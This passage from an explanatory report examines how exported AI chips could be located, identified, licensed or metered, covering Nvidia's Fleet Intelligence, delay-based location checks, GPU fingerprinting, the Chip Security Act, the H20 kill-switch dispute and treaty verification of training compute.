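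The agent also requests an attestation from each GPU, daily or on demand, and sends it to Nvidia's attestation service. Only the attestation uses the GPU's signed firmware and built-in keys.

| Part of the service | Where it runs | What an operator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Host | Edit it or uninstall it |
| Telemetry | Collected by the agent on the host | Withhold it or make it up |
| Firmware measurements | GPU, which signs them | Withhold them, but not forge them without the GPU's key |
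| Verdict on the measurements | Nvidia's servers | Nothing |
| Location estimate | Not disclosed; it uses telemetry and communication delay | Slow the replies down, or perhaps answer from another machine |

The agent installs like any other Linux package, so an operator can remove it with a single command. Nothing in Nvidia's description suggests that the GPU would then stop working. Nvidia would notice that the machine had stopped reporting, but its main means of pressure would be commercial, such as refusing to sell the operator more chips.

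According to Nvidia, Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. Hopper GPUs can also attest, but the service accepts only telemetry from them. An operator could therefore sell 1,000 Hopper H100s, keep the host computers, and run a modified agent that reports plausible temperatures for the missing GPUs.

Little is public about the location estimate. Nvidia's May description of the service does not mention one. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service uses server telemetry and communication delays to judge whether chips are at authorized sites. The reliability of the timing depends heavily on whether the reply comes from the GPU or only from the agent. If the agent can answer alone, an operator could leave a cheap server in Singapore to reply promptly and run the GPUs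 in China. The challenge has to travel to the GPU and back if the GPU must sign each timed reply.

### How a delay limits the distance

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compared several ways of locating chips in 2024. GPS is far more precise than timing, but IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites researchers who faked a GPS signal for about $200. GPS signals also often fail to reach the inside of data centers. Timing is harder to fake because no signal can travel faster than light.

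Suppose an owner declares that a GPU is in Singapore. The verifier has a server there, called a landmark because its position is known:

1. The landmark sends a random number to the GPU and starts a timer.
2. The host passes the number to the GPU, which signs it and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the timer and verifies the signature.
4. The landmark repeats the exchange and keeps the shortest time, since congestion can only make a reply slower. An undated, unsigned plan based on the IAPS work, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests 20 measurements.

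Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds means the GPU is at most about 100 × *t* km from the landmark. If the reply takes 10 ms, the GPU is within about 1,000 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from a GPU in Shenzhen to a landmark in Singapore would take at least 26 ms.

Radio and satellite links can be faster than fiber, so a cautious verifier could use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. The 10 ms reply would then put the GPU within 1,500 km, which still rules out Shenzhen.

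The closer the two cities are, the sooner the reply has to arrive to rule out the other city. The table shows the longest reply time that would do so for each pair, with the landmark in the permitted city. IAPS gives the distances for the last two pairs.

| Permitted city | City to rule out | Distance | Limit for fiber | Limit for light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Shenzhen, China | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |
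| Seoul, South Korea | Qingdao, China | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
| Gdansk, Poland | Kaliningrad, Russia | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |

These times include how long the GPU takes to produce its signature. In Gdansk, a GPU that took a millisecond to sign would fail the test even if it were next to the landmark. The verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but an operator who sped up signing could then move the GPU farther away without detection.

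### Slow replies and shortcuts

An operator can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. If the operator of a GPU in Singapore adds 20 ms to a 10 ms reply, the limit on the GPU's distance from the landmark grows from 1,000 km to 3,000 km, and the result no longer rules out Shenzhen. An operator in Shenzhen cannot use delay to make a GPU appear to be in Singapore, because that would require a faster reply.

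A slow reply is therefore not evidence of smuggling. Internet traffic often takes indirect routes. IAPS describes a route from Moscow to New York on which data travels 11,050 km to cover 7,500 km. Even if nothing else slowed the data, a verifier using the fiber formula would get a limit 47 percent above the true distance. IAPS also tested the stricter vacuum speed on real measurements and estimated that a verifier using that speed might fail to confirm the location of a correctly placed chip more than half the time.

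To reduce such failures, the verifier can calibrate the landmarks by having them time each other over known distances, which shows how slow the network usually is. But a smuggler with a faster connection than usual can exploit this calibration. Suppose a 20 ms round trip usually means a distance of 1,000 km in some region. An operator 2,000 km away with a private, direct fiber line could answer in 20 ms and appear to be only 1,000 km away. IAPS considers this attack possible for an adversary with enough money, because private lines avoid the detours and congestion of the public internet.

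*5G CATS* (2026) quantifies this weakness. The verifier has to accept the slowest honest reply, and each extra millisecond it allows lets an attacker add about 100 km of fiber undetected. On an ordinary 5G mobile network, honest replies took from 27 to 57 ms. That 30 ms range would allow an extra 3,000 km. The proposal instead uses a 5G service designed for low delay, which cut the variation to 2.6 ms in simulation. The verifier could then reject every reply that passed through an extra 300 km of fiber.

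Under the same proposal, a chip that misses a check stops computing until it passes the next one. An earlier idea was to erase a key after a single failure, but that would also have disabled chips whose owners were following the rules. Current data-center GPUs have no 5G radio, so the proposal could apply only to future hardware.

A precise location may be more than an owner wants to reveal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that a chip could add enough delay to its replies that they only just prove it is in the permitted region. The paper also suggests that the chip could do the timing itself and report only whether it is in an allowed area.

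### How accurate the checks are

Published estimates of accuracy vary widely. IAPS gives a range of about 10 to 1,000 km for delay-based methods, depending on the algorithm and the number of landmarks. The unsigned plan cites a European study with 80 landmarks in which the median error was under 100 km. It also reports similar precision in the US with 450 landmarks. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the best case at about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News.

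Most of this research comes from cloud storage, where customers want to know whether a provider has moved their data abroad to save money. IAPS points out that such a provider has much less to gain from cheating than a chip smuggler does, so the published error figures may be too optimistic for export controls. But an export official often needs to know only that a chip is not in China, so an error of several hundred kilometers would be acceptable for a GPU in Singapore.

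The method has already been tried on H100s, with rented cloud servers as landmarks, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Estimates of the cost of a full network vary. IAPS wrote in 2024 that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer later attributed to IAPS an estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the higher figure is small compared with the $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips that a Financial Times investigation, cited by Transformer, found had reached China in three months.

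Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, compared ten ways of checking on exported chips. They rated delay-based checks as highly effective, equal to on-site inspections, and far less invasive. Their main reservation was that the method reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, because they haven't been switched on yet. Smugglers usually divert chips at this stage. A verifier would find out only later, when chips that should have started reporting did not.

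Dummy servers can also fool inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly set up non-working copies of servers, with serial-number stickers, to replace machines they had already sent to China. A timed attestation would have exposed the copies immediately, because a non-working server cannot sign a challenge.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, concluded that timing checks, backed by physical inspections, would produce useful leads at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but that the checks' shortcomings had received too little attention. CSET also wants a certified third party to run the landmark servers used in these checks, to avoid conflicts of interest. Fleet Intelligence does not meet this condition, because Nvidia runs the service that checks its own customers.

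Even a perfect location check would not identify the person using the chip. A company in China could rent GPUs in Malaysia over the internet, and each would correctly report that it was in Malaysia. The Commerce Department's November rules were meant to close this gap.

### Recognizing a GPU without its key

A stolen device key would defeat these timing checks, because an ordinary computer in Singapore could answer every challenge on time while the GPU worked elsewhere. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying each GPU by small physical differences that arise in manufacturing.

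The program makes the GPU's streaming multiprocessors repeatedly read a shared counter and add one to it, all at the same time. The number each one reads shows its place in the order. The order differs slightly from chip to chip, so the full list of results can serve as a fingerprint.

To prevent replayed answers, the program takes a random number, called the seed, that determines which threads take part and how long each waits. Every seed gives a different fingerprint. The verifier records fingerprints for many seeds before the chip is sold, then uses a new seed for each check.

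Tee and Happel rented 24 H200 GPUs and ran the program ten times with each of two seeds on every GPU, for 480 runs. For each GPU and seed, they registered eight runs as fingerprints and used the other two as tests. They compared each test run with all the registered fingerprints for the same seed and picked the closest.

| Method | Correct identifications | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
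| One test run | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| Better match of two test runs | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

Random guessing would have been right about 4 percent of the time, so the chips clearly differ. But the test was easier than real enforcement, because every GPU in it was already registered and the program only had to choose the best match out of 24. A verifier would also have to reject an unregistered chip or a computer that imitated a registered one. Tee and Happel acknowledge they still need to test more GPUs and find out whether the fingerprints survive transport, temperature changes and years of use.

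Timing is another difficulty, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. An operator who made the program 1 percent faster, for example by overclocking the GPU, would save 29 ms, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km, which is farther than from Singapore to Shenzhen. The verifier could check the location with a quick signed reply and use the fingerprint only to confirm the chip's identity, but a smuggler with a stolen key could then answer the location check in Singapore and forward the fingerprint check to China.

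Registering a GPU before sale would also take nearly 12 hours if the verifier were to check it once a day for five years. Those checks would need about 1,800 seeds, each run eight times during registration, as in the test.

The method still has an advantage for countries that do not trust Nvidia. The fingerprinting program runs on the compute cores like any other program, so it needs neither Nvidia's signature nor its keys. A foreign inspector with access to the chips before installation could register them independently. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes timing measurements that serve a similar aim. A cloud customer can make them on a consumer card without special hardware or a key from the manufacturer.

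### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia's requirement is a company policy, which Nvidia can change or drop. Congress is considering a law, the Chip Security Act, that would require checks on all exports of advanced AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others introduced a companion bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026.

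Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main provisions of that version. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to reliably show whether a chip has been diverted to a prohibited destination. It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Commerce would choose among several options, including periodic on-site audits, company statements and location checks based on timing. Audits would allow data centers without an internet connection to comply. The Act would not require a kill switch, a point stressed in *The Chip Security Act* by CAIS Action Fund, which is campaigning for the bill.

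Commerce could accept Fleet Intelligence as such a mechanism, since software alone is enough. A separate provision would make a chip's failure to report a legal matter as well as a commercial one, which would make it riskier to uninstall the agent. Companies would have to inform the Bureau of Industry and Security if a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still where it should be and the problem was not fixed within a reasonable time.

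Rehman objects that the deadlines are too long. The original bill allowed 180 days for the first requirement instead of a year. Commerce would also study stronger mechanisms for up to two years and could then take another two to require them. If the Act became law in December 2026, they might not be required until the end of 2030. Rehman also wants the audits to be unannounced, because an owner who knows the date can prepare.

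In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's location-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said in a November interview with MIT Technology Review, summarized by Newsroom America, that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this.

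The two statements conflict less than they seem to. The H100 demonstration showed that a signed reply can be timed, but it is much less certain that the method would work for every exported chip, on poor networks and against a determined smuggler. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects more broadly that tracking is not feasible at scale, because chips sit inside servers that are part of complicated installations. This is less of a problem for a check that the GPU answers itself. The association's description also does not fit on-site audits, which the Act permits and inspectors have carried out for years.

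The Chip Security Act's supporters hope to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). In November, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills senators were considering for inclusion. Rehman reported on November 18 that negotiations were continuing and the final text was due in December.

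## The dispute over remote disablement of Nvidia chips

The location checks in the Chip Security Act would show where a chip is but would not stop it from working. Whether Nvidia's chips could be disabled remotely became a public dispute in the summer of 2025, when China's internet regulator accused the company of selling chips with that capability.

The dispute concerned the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export rules, according to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025). On July 31, about two weeks after the US government let Nvidia resume H20 sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned the company to explain the chip's "backdoor security risks". A backdoor is a hidden way to enter or control a system. TRT World quoted the CAC's statement, which mentioned US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. The CAC also claimed that American AI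 experts had revealed mature technology for locating Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely.

Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", as CTV News reported. A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. The CAC had demanded an explanation and supporting documents.

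The CAC's statement did not name the experts or explain how a shutdown would work. American researchers had proposed such features. In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested "operating licenses", which would tie a chip's functioning to a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renewed periodically (CNAS (2024)). That proposal was for future chips and is not evidence that the H20 has such a feature. Nvidia's denial is hard to check because outsiders cannot read the company's encrypted firmware.

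### Nvidia's argument

On August 5, Nvidia set out its position in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies the author as David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer. Reber wrote that Nvidia GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He was answering Beijing with "do not" and American policymakers who wanted to require such controls with "should not".

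Reber argued mainly that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Good security uses several layers of protection, so one flaw cannot bring down a whole system. An attacker who gained control of a kill switch could disable GPUs everywhere, including those in MRI machines and air-traffic radar.

Nvidia's firmware already has a similar weakness, because anyone who obtained the signing key could sign a release that stopped the chip from working. But owners would still have to install that release, while a kill switch would act on chips already in use. Reber's objection therefore holds against a remote off command. His examples are less convincing, because the American proposals are narrower than those examples imply. CNAS wanted licenses mainly for specialized data-center AI chips, and the Chip Security Act would not require security mechanisms on chips designed and marketed for other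 purposes.

Reber's second premise drew on the history of the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but let the government decrypt them using stored keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and Reber argued that the government's access alone was enough to undermine users' confidence.

CAIS Action Fund rejects the comparison with Clipper. It points out that location checks need no new hardware and cannot read a customer's data, and that companies would run them openly. This is a good defense of location checks, but only part of it applies to disablement. A license check would not need to read anyone's data either, but it might well need new hardware, and a government might hold the keys. Foreign buyers could distrust such a chip for much the same reason that users distrusted Clipper.

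The last premise was consent. Reber wrote that people choose whether to turn on "find my phone" or remote wipe, whereas a GPU kill switch would be like a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. CAIS Action Fund uses this distinction to support the Act, arguing that location software under the owner's control would pass Nvidia's own test. Disablement cannot pass it so easily, because an owner who could turn off the mechanism would do so as soon as it threatened to stop the chip. A buyer could agree to a license condition when ordering the chip, which would at least make the arrangement open, but someone who later bought the chip from a smuggler would not have agreed to the condition.

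### What the Chip Security Act excludes

On June 28, Huizenga offered the House a version of the Act (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026) that lists things it should not be read as directing the Commerce Department to do. One is to require mechanisms that could interfere with how a covered chip works, and the clause gives kill switches and geofencing as examples. Geofencing would make a chip stop or limit its work outside a permitted area.

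CAIS Action Fund describes the clause as a prohibition. FDD Action (2026), which also supports the bill, wrote that the clause keeps required mechanisms from affecting how chips function. The wording is weaker than either description. The Act would not order Commerce to require a kill switch, but the clause does not forbid Commerce to require one under another law. The same list also preserves the department's other enforcement powers.

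The clause is still clearly weaker than an earlier version. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposed that version, it would have told Commerce to assess mechanisms that reduce a chip's performance or switch it off. The current text would have Commerce study ways to prevent "unauthorized use". That phrase is broad enough to cover licenses, but studying these methods would not make them mandatory.

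The Act may soon become law. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3 to add it to the annual defense bill. His was the last approval needed for that step, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

### An off command or an expiring license

A remote off command would be a signed message. The chip would verify the signature, much as it verifies firmware, and then halt. The message would be hard to deliver because a GPU receives everything through the host. The owner could block the message at the network or disconnect the data center. Some readers of *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) doubted the CAC's claim for this reason.

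One suggestion was to send "stay alive" signals instead. The chip would work only while the signals kept arriving, so blocking them would stop it. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, and an expiring license works the same way. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) adopts this approach because there is no reliable way to reach shielded, disconnected chips in unknown places.

| | Remote off command | Expiring license |
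|---|---|---|
| What the authority does to stop a chip | Sends a message | Stops sending licenses |
| If the owner blocks communication | The chip keeps working | The chip stops when its license runs out |
| Time until the chip stops | Seconds, if the message arrives | Up to the full license period, or longer if the owner has saved licenses |
| If the authority's server fails | Nothing happens | Honest owners' chips eventually stop |
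| What a thief could do with the key | Switch off any chip within reach | Keep any chip running |

Expiring licenses do not require a chip to stay online. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that owners could bring licenses to disconnected chips on physical media.

If the H20 depended on frequent renewals, its operators would have noticed the requests, and offline H20s would have stopped working. A remote off switch would be harder to rule out, because it would do nothing until someone sent the right message.

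### How the chip would check a license

Petrie's 2024 design is the most detailed plan for adding licenses to existing chips. After secure boot, the firmware would look for an unused license in the chip's memory and check it before allowing any calculations.

The chip checks the regulator's signature with a public key in the firmware file. Because Nvidia's own signature protects that file, an owner cannot replace the key. Nvidia could still replace it by signing a new release with a different key, so the regulator would continue to depend on Nvidia.

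Each license names one chip, because an owner could otherwise copy the license to thousands of GPUs. The chip's identifier must be permanent, and the owner must be able to read it to apply for a license.

The firmware must also measure use in a way the owner cannot turn back. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track running time. Any allowance left on a license disappears when the power goes off, so an owner who restarts the chip only loses computing time. To catch tampering, the firmware could compare several counters and cancel the rest of the license if their counts differ. A faulty counter would then also stop the chip of an owner who hadn't tampered with it.

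The chip also has to reject licenses that have already been used. Serial numbers only rise, so it only needs to store the latest one. In the simplest scheme, storing it in fuses takes one fuse bit per license. If a chip had 100 spare bits and a working life of five years, each license would have to last at least 18 days, and every restart would use up another license. When fuses are too scarce, the chip can generate a random number at start-up and accept only a license that contains it. A saved or copied license would then be useless, but the owner would have to contact the regulator after every restart.

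Finally, some component has to restrict the chip when it lacks a valid license. On a Blackwell GPU, GSP-RM could keep the chip at its boot speed or not set it up until the license passed verification. Petrie does not specify how this step would work and acknowledges that owners might find a way to disable it.

An owner could evade the licensing rule by reinstalling firmware that predates it. Rollback protection, the rising minimum version number described earlier, prevents this. Suppose version 11 is the first release with the license check. Once the chip has raised its minimum to 11, it rejects version 10. If version 12 has a security flaw, Nvidia can fix it in version 13 and raise the minimum again, but a chip whose owner stays on version 12 keeps the flaw.

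Petrie inferred from Nvidia's product brief for the H100 NVL that the chip already had the necessary protection. The brief describes a separate security device, the CEC, that checks the GPU's firmware ROM before the GPU may boot from it. The host loads GSP-RM from a driver file rather than from that ROM, so if Nvidia put the license check in GSP-RM, it would also need a minimum version for that file.

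### Ten thousand GPUs on seven-day licenses

Suppose a company runs 10,000 GPUs under Petrie's 2024 design. Each license allows 1.21 × 10^15 clock cycles, enough for seven days at 2 billion cycles a second. The company started its chips at different times, so about 1,430 licenses run out each day. The company fetches each chip's next license two days early, and the chip stores it until it is needed.

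If the regulator's server then fails, a chip that has just received its next license can run for nine more days, while one that was about to fetch its license can run for only two. No chips stop for the first two days. After that, about 1,430 stop each day until all of them have stopped by the end of the ninth day.

If the server comes back after four days, about 2,860 chips will have stopped, for an average of one day each. The company will have lost around 7 percent of its computing capacity over those four days. A large training job might lose more computing time, since its chips work in step and losing a few can interrupt the rest. If the company had started every GPU at the same moment, the whole cluster would stop together.

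The same delay helps a smuggler. If someone diverted 500 of the GPUs and the regulator stopped issuing licenses for them, each GPU could still arrive with one unused license and work for another seven days, because it uses no cycles while it is switched off. One-day licenses would reduce this to a day, but they would also give honest owners much less time to deal with a failed server.

Some owners might save up licenses in case the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that, before granting a new license, the regulator could require an attestation that the chip had used its previous one.

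### Chips already sold and chips not yet made

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware version would take about three months to demonstrate and six to make more robust, and that chip makers could begin using it within a year. A stronger version in new hardware would take two to four years.

| Part of the mechanism | Update to a chip already sold | New silicon in Petrie's 2025 design |
|---|---|---|
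| Regulator's public key | Stored in Nvidia's signed firmware | Fixed in the circuit |
| Usage allowance | One allowance, managed by firmware | A separate allowance in each security block |
| Protection against reuse | Spare fuses, or a new request at every start | A random number generator in each block |
| Refusal to work | A firmware routine | Thousands of circuits that the chip's calculations depend on |

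The security blocks in the last column are small circuits spread across the chip. Each checks its own licenses and controls a simple but essential task, such as sending data left or right. Its allowance is zero whenever the power comes on, so the smuggled GPUs in the example would not work at all until someone licensed them again.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or under 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. Nobody has shown that such a chip would withstand a skilled attacker, and Petrie's paper describes a design but no test chip.

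Other researchers disagree about how much new hardware is needed for licenses. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* accepts that firmware or driver changes may be enough for some such mechanisms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects that manufacturers would have to harden the chips. The answer depends largely on who is trying to evade the restrictions. A firmware check might deter a company unwilling to risk its warranty, but Petrie concedes that it would be vulnerable to physical attacks.

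A firmware update also has to be installed on the chip, because rollback protection has no effect on a GPU that has never run the new firmware. Nvidia could require the new firmware for future drivers and CUDA features, which would pressure owners who want them. But an owner satisfied with the current software could disconnect the machines and ignore the update. Owners of smuggled chips would have the strongest reason to do this, and the warranty and sales conditions that Petrie proposes would have little effect on them. The manufacturer could install the licensing firmware on new GPUs and raise the minimum version before selling them.

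### Nvidia's licenses for virtual GPUs

Nvidia already reduces the performance of GPUs whose users lack a license. Its virtual GPU (vGPU) software lets several virtual machines share a data-center GPU, and customers pay for licenses to use it. Nvidia's documentation for version 16 describes what happens without one:

| Time since start | Effect |
|---|---|
| Under 20 minutes | Full performance |
| After 20 minutes | At most 15 frames per second, and slower CUDA programs |
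| After 24 hours | At most 3 frames per second, and CUDA stops |

The restrictions end when the virtual machine gets a license, according to Nvidia's *About GRID Licensing Reference*. The virtual machine normally gets the license over the network from a license server.

This is a working system of disablement, but much weaker than the ones Petrie describes. Nvidia calls it "software enforcement" in its documentation, and the clock starts when the virtual machine boots and loads the vGPU driver. The enforcement therefore appears to depend on that driver, which runs on the host's CPU, and not on the GPU's signed firmware. Under the documented rule, restarting the virtual machine should also restart the clock and give an unlicensed user another 20 minutes at full speed. In Petrie's designs, a restart discards any remaining allowance.

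Other details suggest that Nvidia designed the system with paying customers in mind, not smugglers. If a virtual machine shuts down improperly, the server keeps its license reserved for seven days under the machine's network address (Nvidia 2025). Administrators can shorten this period with a setting inside the virtual machine. According to an older guide, Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, the software checked for only one license when a virtual machine used several physical GPUs, and only the user agreement obliged the customer to buy the rest.

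Companies that buy vGPU software have a contract with Nvidia and usually want its support, so they have little reason to cheat. They also know about the restrictions in advance, so the licensing system does not conflict with Nvidia's objection to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent. The system still shows that customers will accept a GPU that slows down without a license, at least when the license is for extra software and its expiry does not stop the machine immediately.

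### Failed renewals, stolen keys and lost buyers

If chips need licenses that expire, a fault in the licensing system, such as a broken network or a clerical error by the regulator, can stop chips whose owners have done nothing wrong. Petrie's 2025 paper recommends licenses that last for days, so that there is time to deliver replacements by satellite or on a storage device. The worst case is the loss of every copy of the signing key, which would permanently disable all the chips that rely on it. Petrie therefore wants encrypted backups of the key in several places.

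Slowing chips down would be less harmful than stopping them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* includes slowing them as an option when a license expires. A hospital's system might still work at a tenth of its normal speed, but smugglers would also be able to keep using their chips at that speed.

Backing up the license-signing key makes it harder to lose but gives thieves more places to steal it. A thief with the key could issue unlimited licenses and remove the limit from every chip that accepted them. The thief could not use the key to shut chips down, so Reber's warning about a gift to hackers applies better to an off command than to a license. To shut down licensed chips, an attacker would have to block renewals for longer than the license period or destroy the key. A thief with Nvidia's firmware key could sign a release that contained no license check.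 Lapsus$ obtained two of Nvidia's Windows certificates in a 2022 intrusion, which showed that the company's signing keys can be stolen.

Petrie suggests dividing the authority to sign among several regulators. If a license needed signatures from two out of three, a thief would have to steal two keys, and no single regulator could approve or block a chip. Requiring all three signatures would make theft harder, but any one regulator could then stop every chip by refusing to sign. Rival governments would find that power especially hard to accept.

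Authorities do not need remote disablement to stop a data center they can reach. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that an operator could unplug the building, or only the AI chips, and that inspectors could confirm this from the power consumption. Unplugging the whole building would also stop any other work there. Licenses are mainly useful when the authority does not know where the chips are or the operator refuses to cooperate.

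The commercial cost is the hardest to estimate. Chinese experts quoted in CTILS's *Experts* (2025) predicted that a proven backdoor would badly damage Nvidia's business worldwide. The experts were defending Beijing's position, but Nvidia also believes that kill switches would destroy trust in American technology. Neither the experts nor Nvidia gave figures for how many buyers would leave.

China may now matter less to the calculation. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from the country, although it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there last quarter, according to Faisal. Buyers elsewhere would have to consider whether Washington might refuse to renew their licenses. Petrie argues that chip makers could gain from the mechanism if it let them sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. Those customers might prefer a licensed Nvidia chip to none, but buyers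 who can already get unrestricted chips would not have that reason to accept one.

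## Proposals to verify AI treaties through the chip

Expiring licenses would let one government stop chips in another country. Two rival governments that agreed to limit AI development would probably want a weaker power at first, the ability to check each other's compliance. An inspector would want to know how many AI chips a country has, where they are, how much they compute, and whether they are training a large model.

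| Inspector's question | What signed firmware can report now | What new firmware could add | What a chip cannot establish alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips are there? | The identity of each chip that answers a challenge | Regular check-ins | The number of undeclared chips |
| Where are they? | A signed reply whose delay limits the chip's distance | A statement that the chip is in a permitted area | The location of a chip that does not answer |
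| How much do they compute? | No signed total | A running total of operations | The work of undeclared chips |
| Are they training a large model? | Nothing | A log of programs and of data exchanged with other chips | Whether the same run continues on undeclared chips |

Attestation and timed replies already help to count and locate chips, but no comparable method measures what they compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated the readiness of 20 proposed mechanisms and placed on-chip metering among those that are plausible but lack a working prototype. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus another four years for enough chips to have the feature.

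### A cap of 10^26 operations

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train a model with more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is one addition or multiplication. A 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, used the same number as the threshold for reporting a training run to the government. An H100 can sustain about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so reaching the cap would take

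10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 GPU-seconds,

or about 2.9 million GPU-days. A company with 29,000 H100s would get there in 100 days. Each GPU would contribute about 3.5 × 10^21 operations.

An inspector could estimate how much computation an H100 is doing from its performance counters. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) combines the clock speed with how busy the tensor cores are, the units that multiply matrices, to estimate what share of a GPU's capacity is in use. An H100's tensor cores can do roughly 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so a GPU at 40 percent of capacity is doing about 4 × 10^14. The chip handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast, so the same 40 percent would mean about 8 × 10^14. The inspector would therefore also need a record of the number format.

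An inspector who distrusts a chip's owner could not rely on these counters. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, users can reset them, and Nvidia turns them off in confidential mode. A treaty would need a meter that the owner cannot reset and that keeps its total when the power is off. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is too slow and wears out too quickly to record every operation. The paper suggests saving the total about once an hour and adding a capacitor that holds enough charge to save it once more if the power fails. Without the capacitor, an owner could cut the power after 59 minutes and leave 1.4 × 10^18 operations unrecorded.

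A correct total for every GPU would still not settle whether the company had broken the agreement. Ten models trained with 10^25 operations each would add up to the same total as one trained with 10^26, and the agreement allows the ten. The inspector also has to find out which chips worked together, which means logging the links between them:

| What to log | What it would show about the 29,000-GPU run |
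|---|---|
| Tensor-core operations and number format | How much computing each GPU did |
| Traffic on NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs | Which GPUs in a server worked together |
| Traffic between servers | Which of about 3,600 eight-GPU servers shared the run |
| Traffic on PCIe, the connection to the host | Training data arriving and copies of the model leaving |

No single component can track data through the whole system. A GPU can count the data it sends to the host but may have no record of where the host forwards it, and a network switch has information only about the devices plugged into it. Nvidia's firmware could log the GPU's traffic, but the switches may come from another company.

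*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes to solve this by attaching the operation count to the data. A separate "guarantee processor" beside each AI chip would sign a receipt for every intermediate result, recording how many operations had gone into it. The next chip would add its own operations to the count and pass the receipt on, so the finished model would carry the total for the whole run.

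Adding up the receipts would count some work twice. Suppose GPU A performs 100 operations and sends the result to B and C, which each perform 50 more and send their results to D. The receipts from B and C would each show 150 operations, including A's 100, so D would record 300, although the three GPUs performed only 200. Each receipt therefore has to record where its operations came from as well as how many there were.

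### Split runs and hidden chips

A company could try to evade the cap by training in two stages. It would train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, save the weights (the numbers that make up the model), and load them into what looked like a new run of the same size. Each run would be under the cap, but the finished model would have used 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A receipt attached to the weights would reveal this, so the company would have to disguise the weights as ordinary training data, which needs no receipt.

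*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers delaying a cluster's use of outside data. The delay might have to last months to stop a company from joining several training runs into a longer one. That could be acceptable for training on a fixed dataset, but it would make answering users' questions impossible, so the two would probably need separate clusters.

The company could also run two clusters of 14,500 GPUs at the same time, each reporting 5 × 10^25 operations. To train a single model, the clusters would have to keep exchanging updates, and a delay of a few seconds on each exchange might slow them significantly. However, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* warns that a few tampered devices could secretly link the clusters, which would be much cheaper than tampering with every GPU. Developers are also getting better at training over slow connections. *Hardware-Level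 Governance of AI Compute* reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

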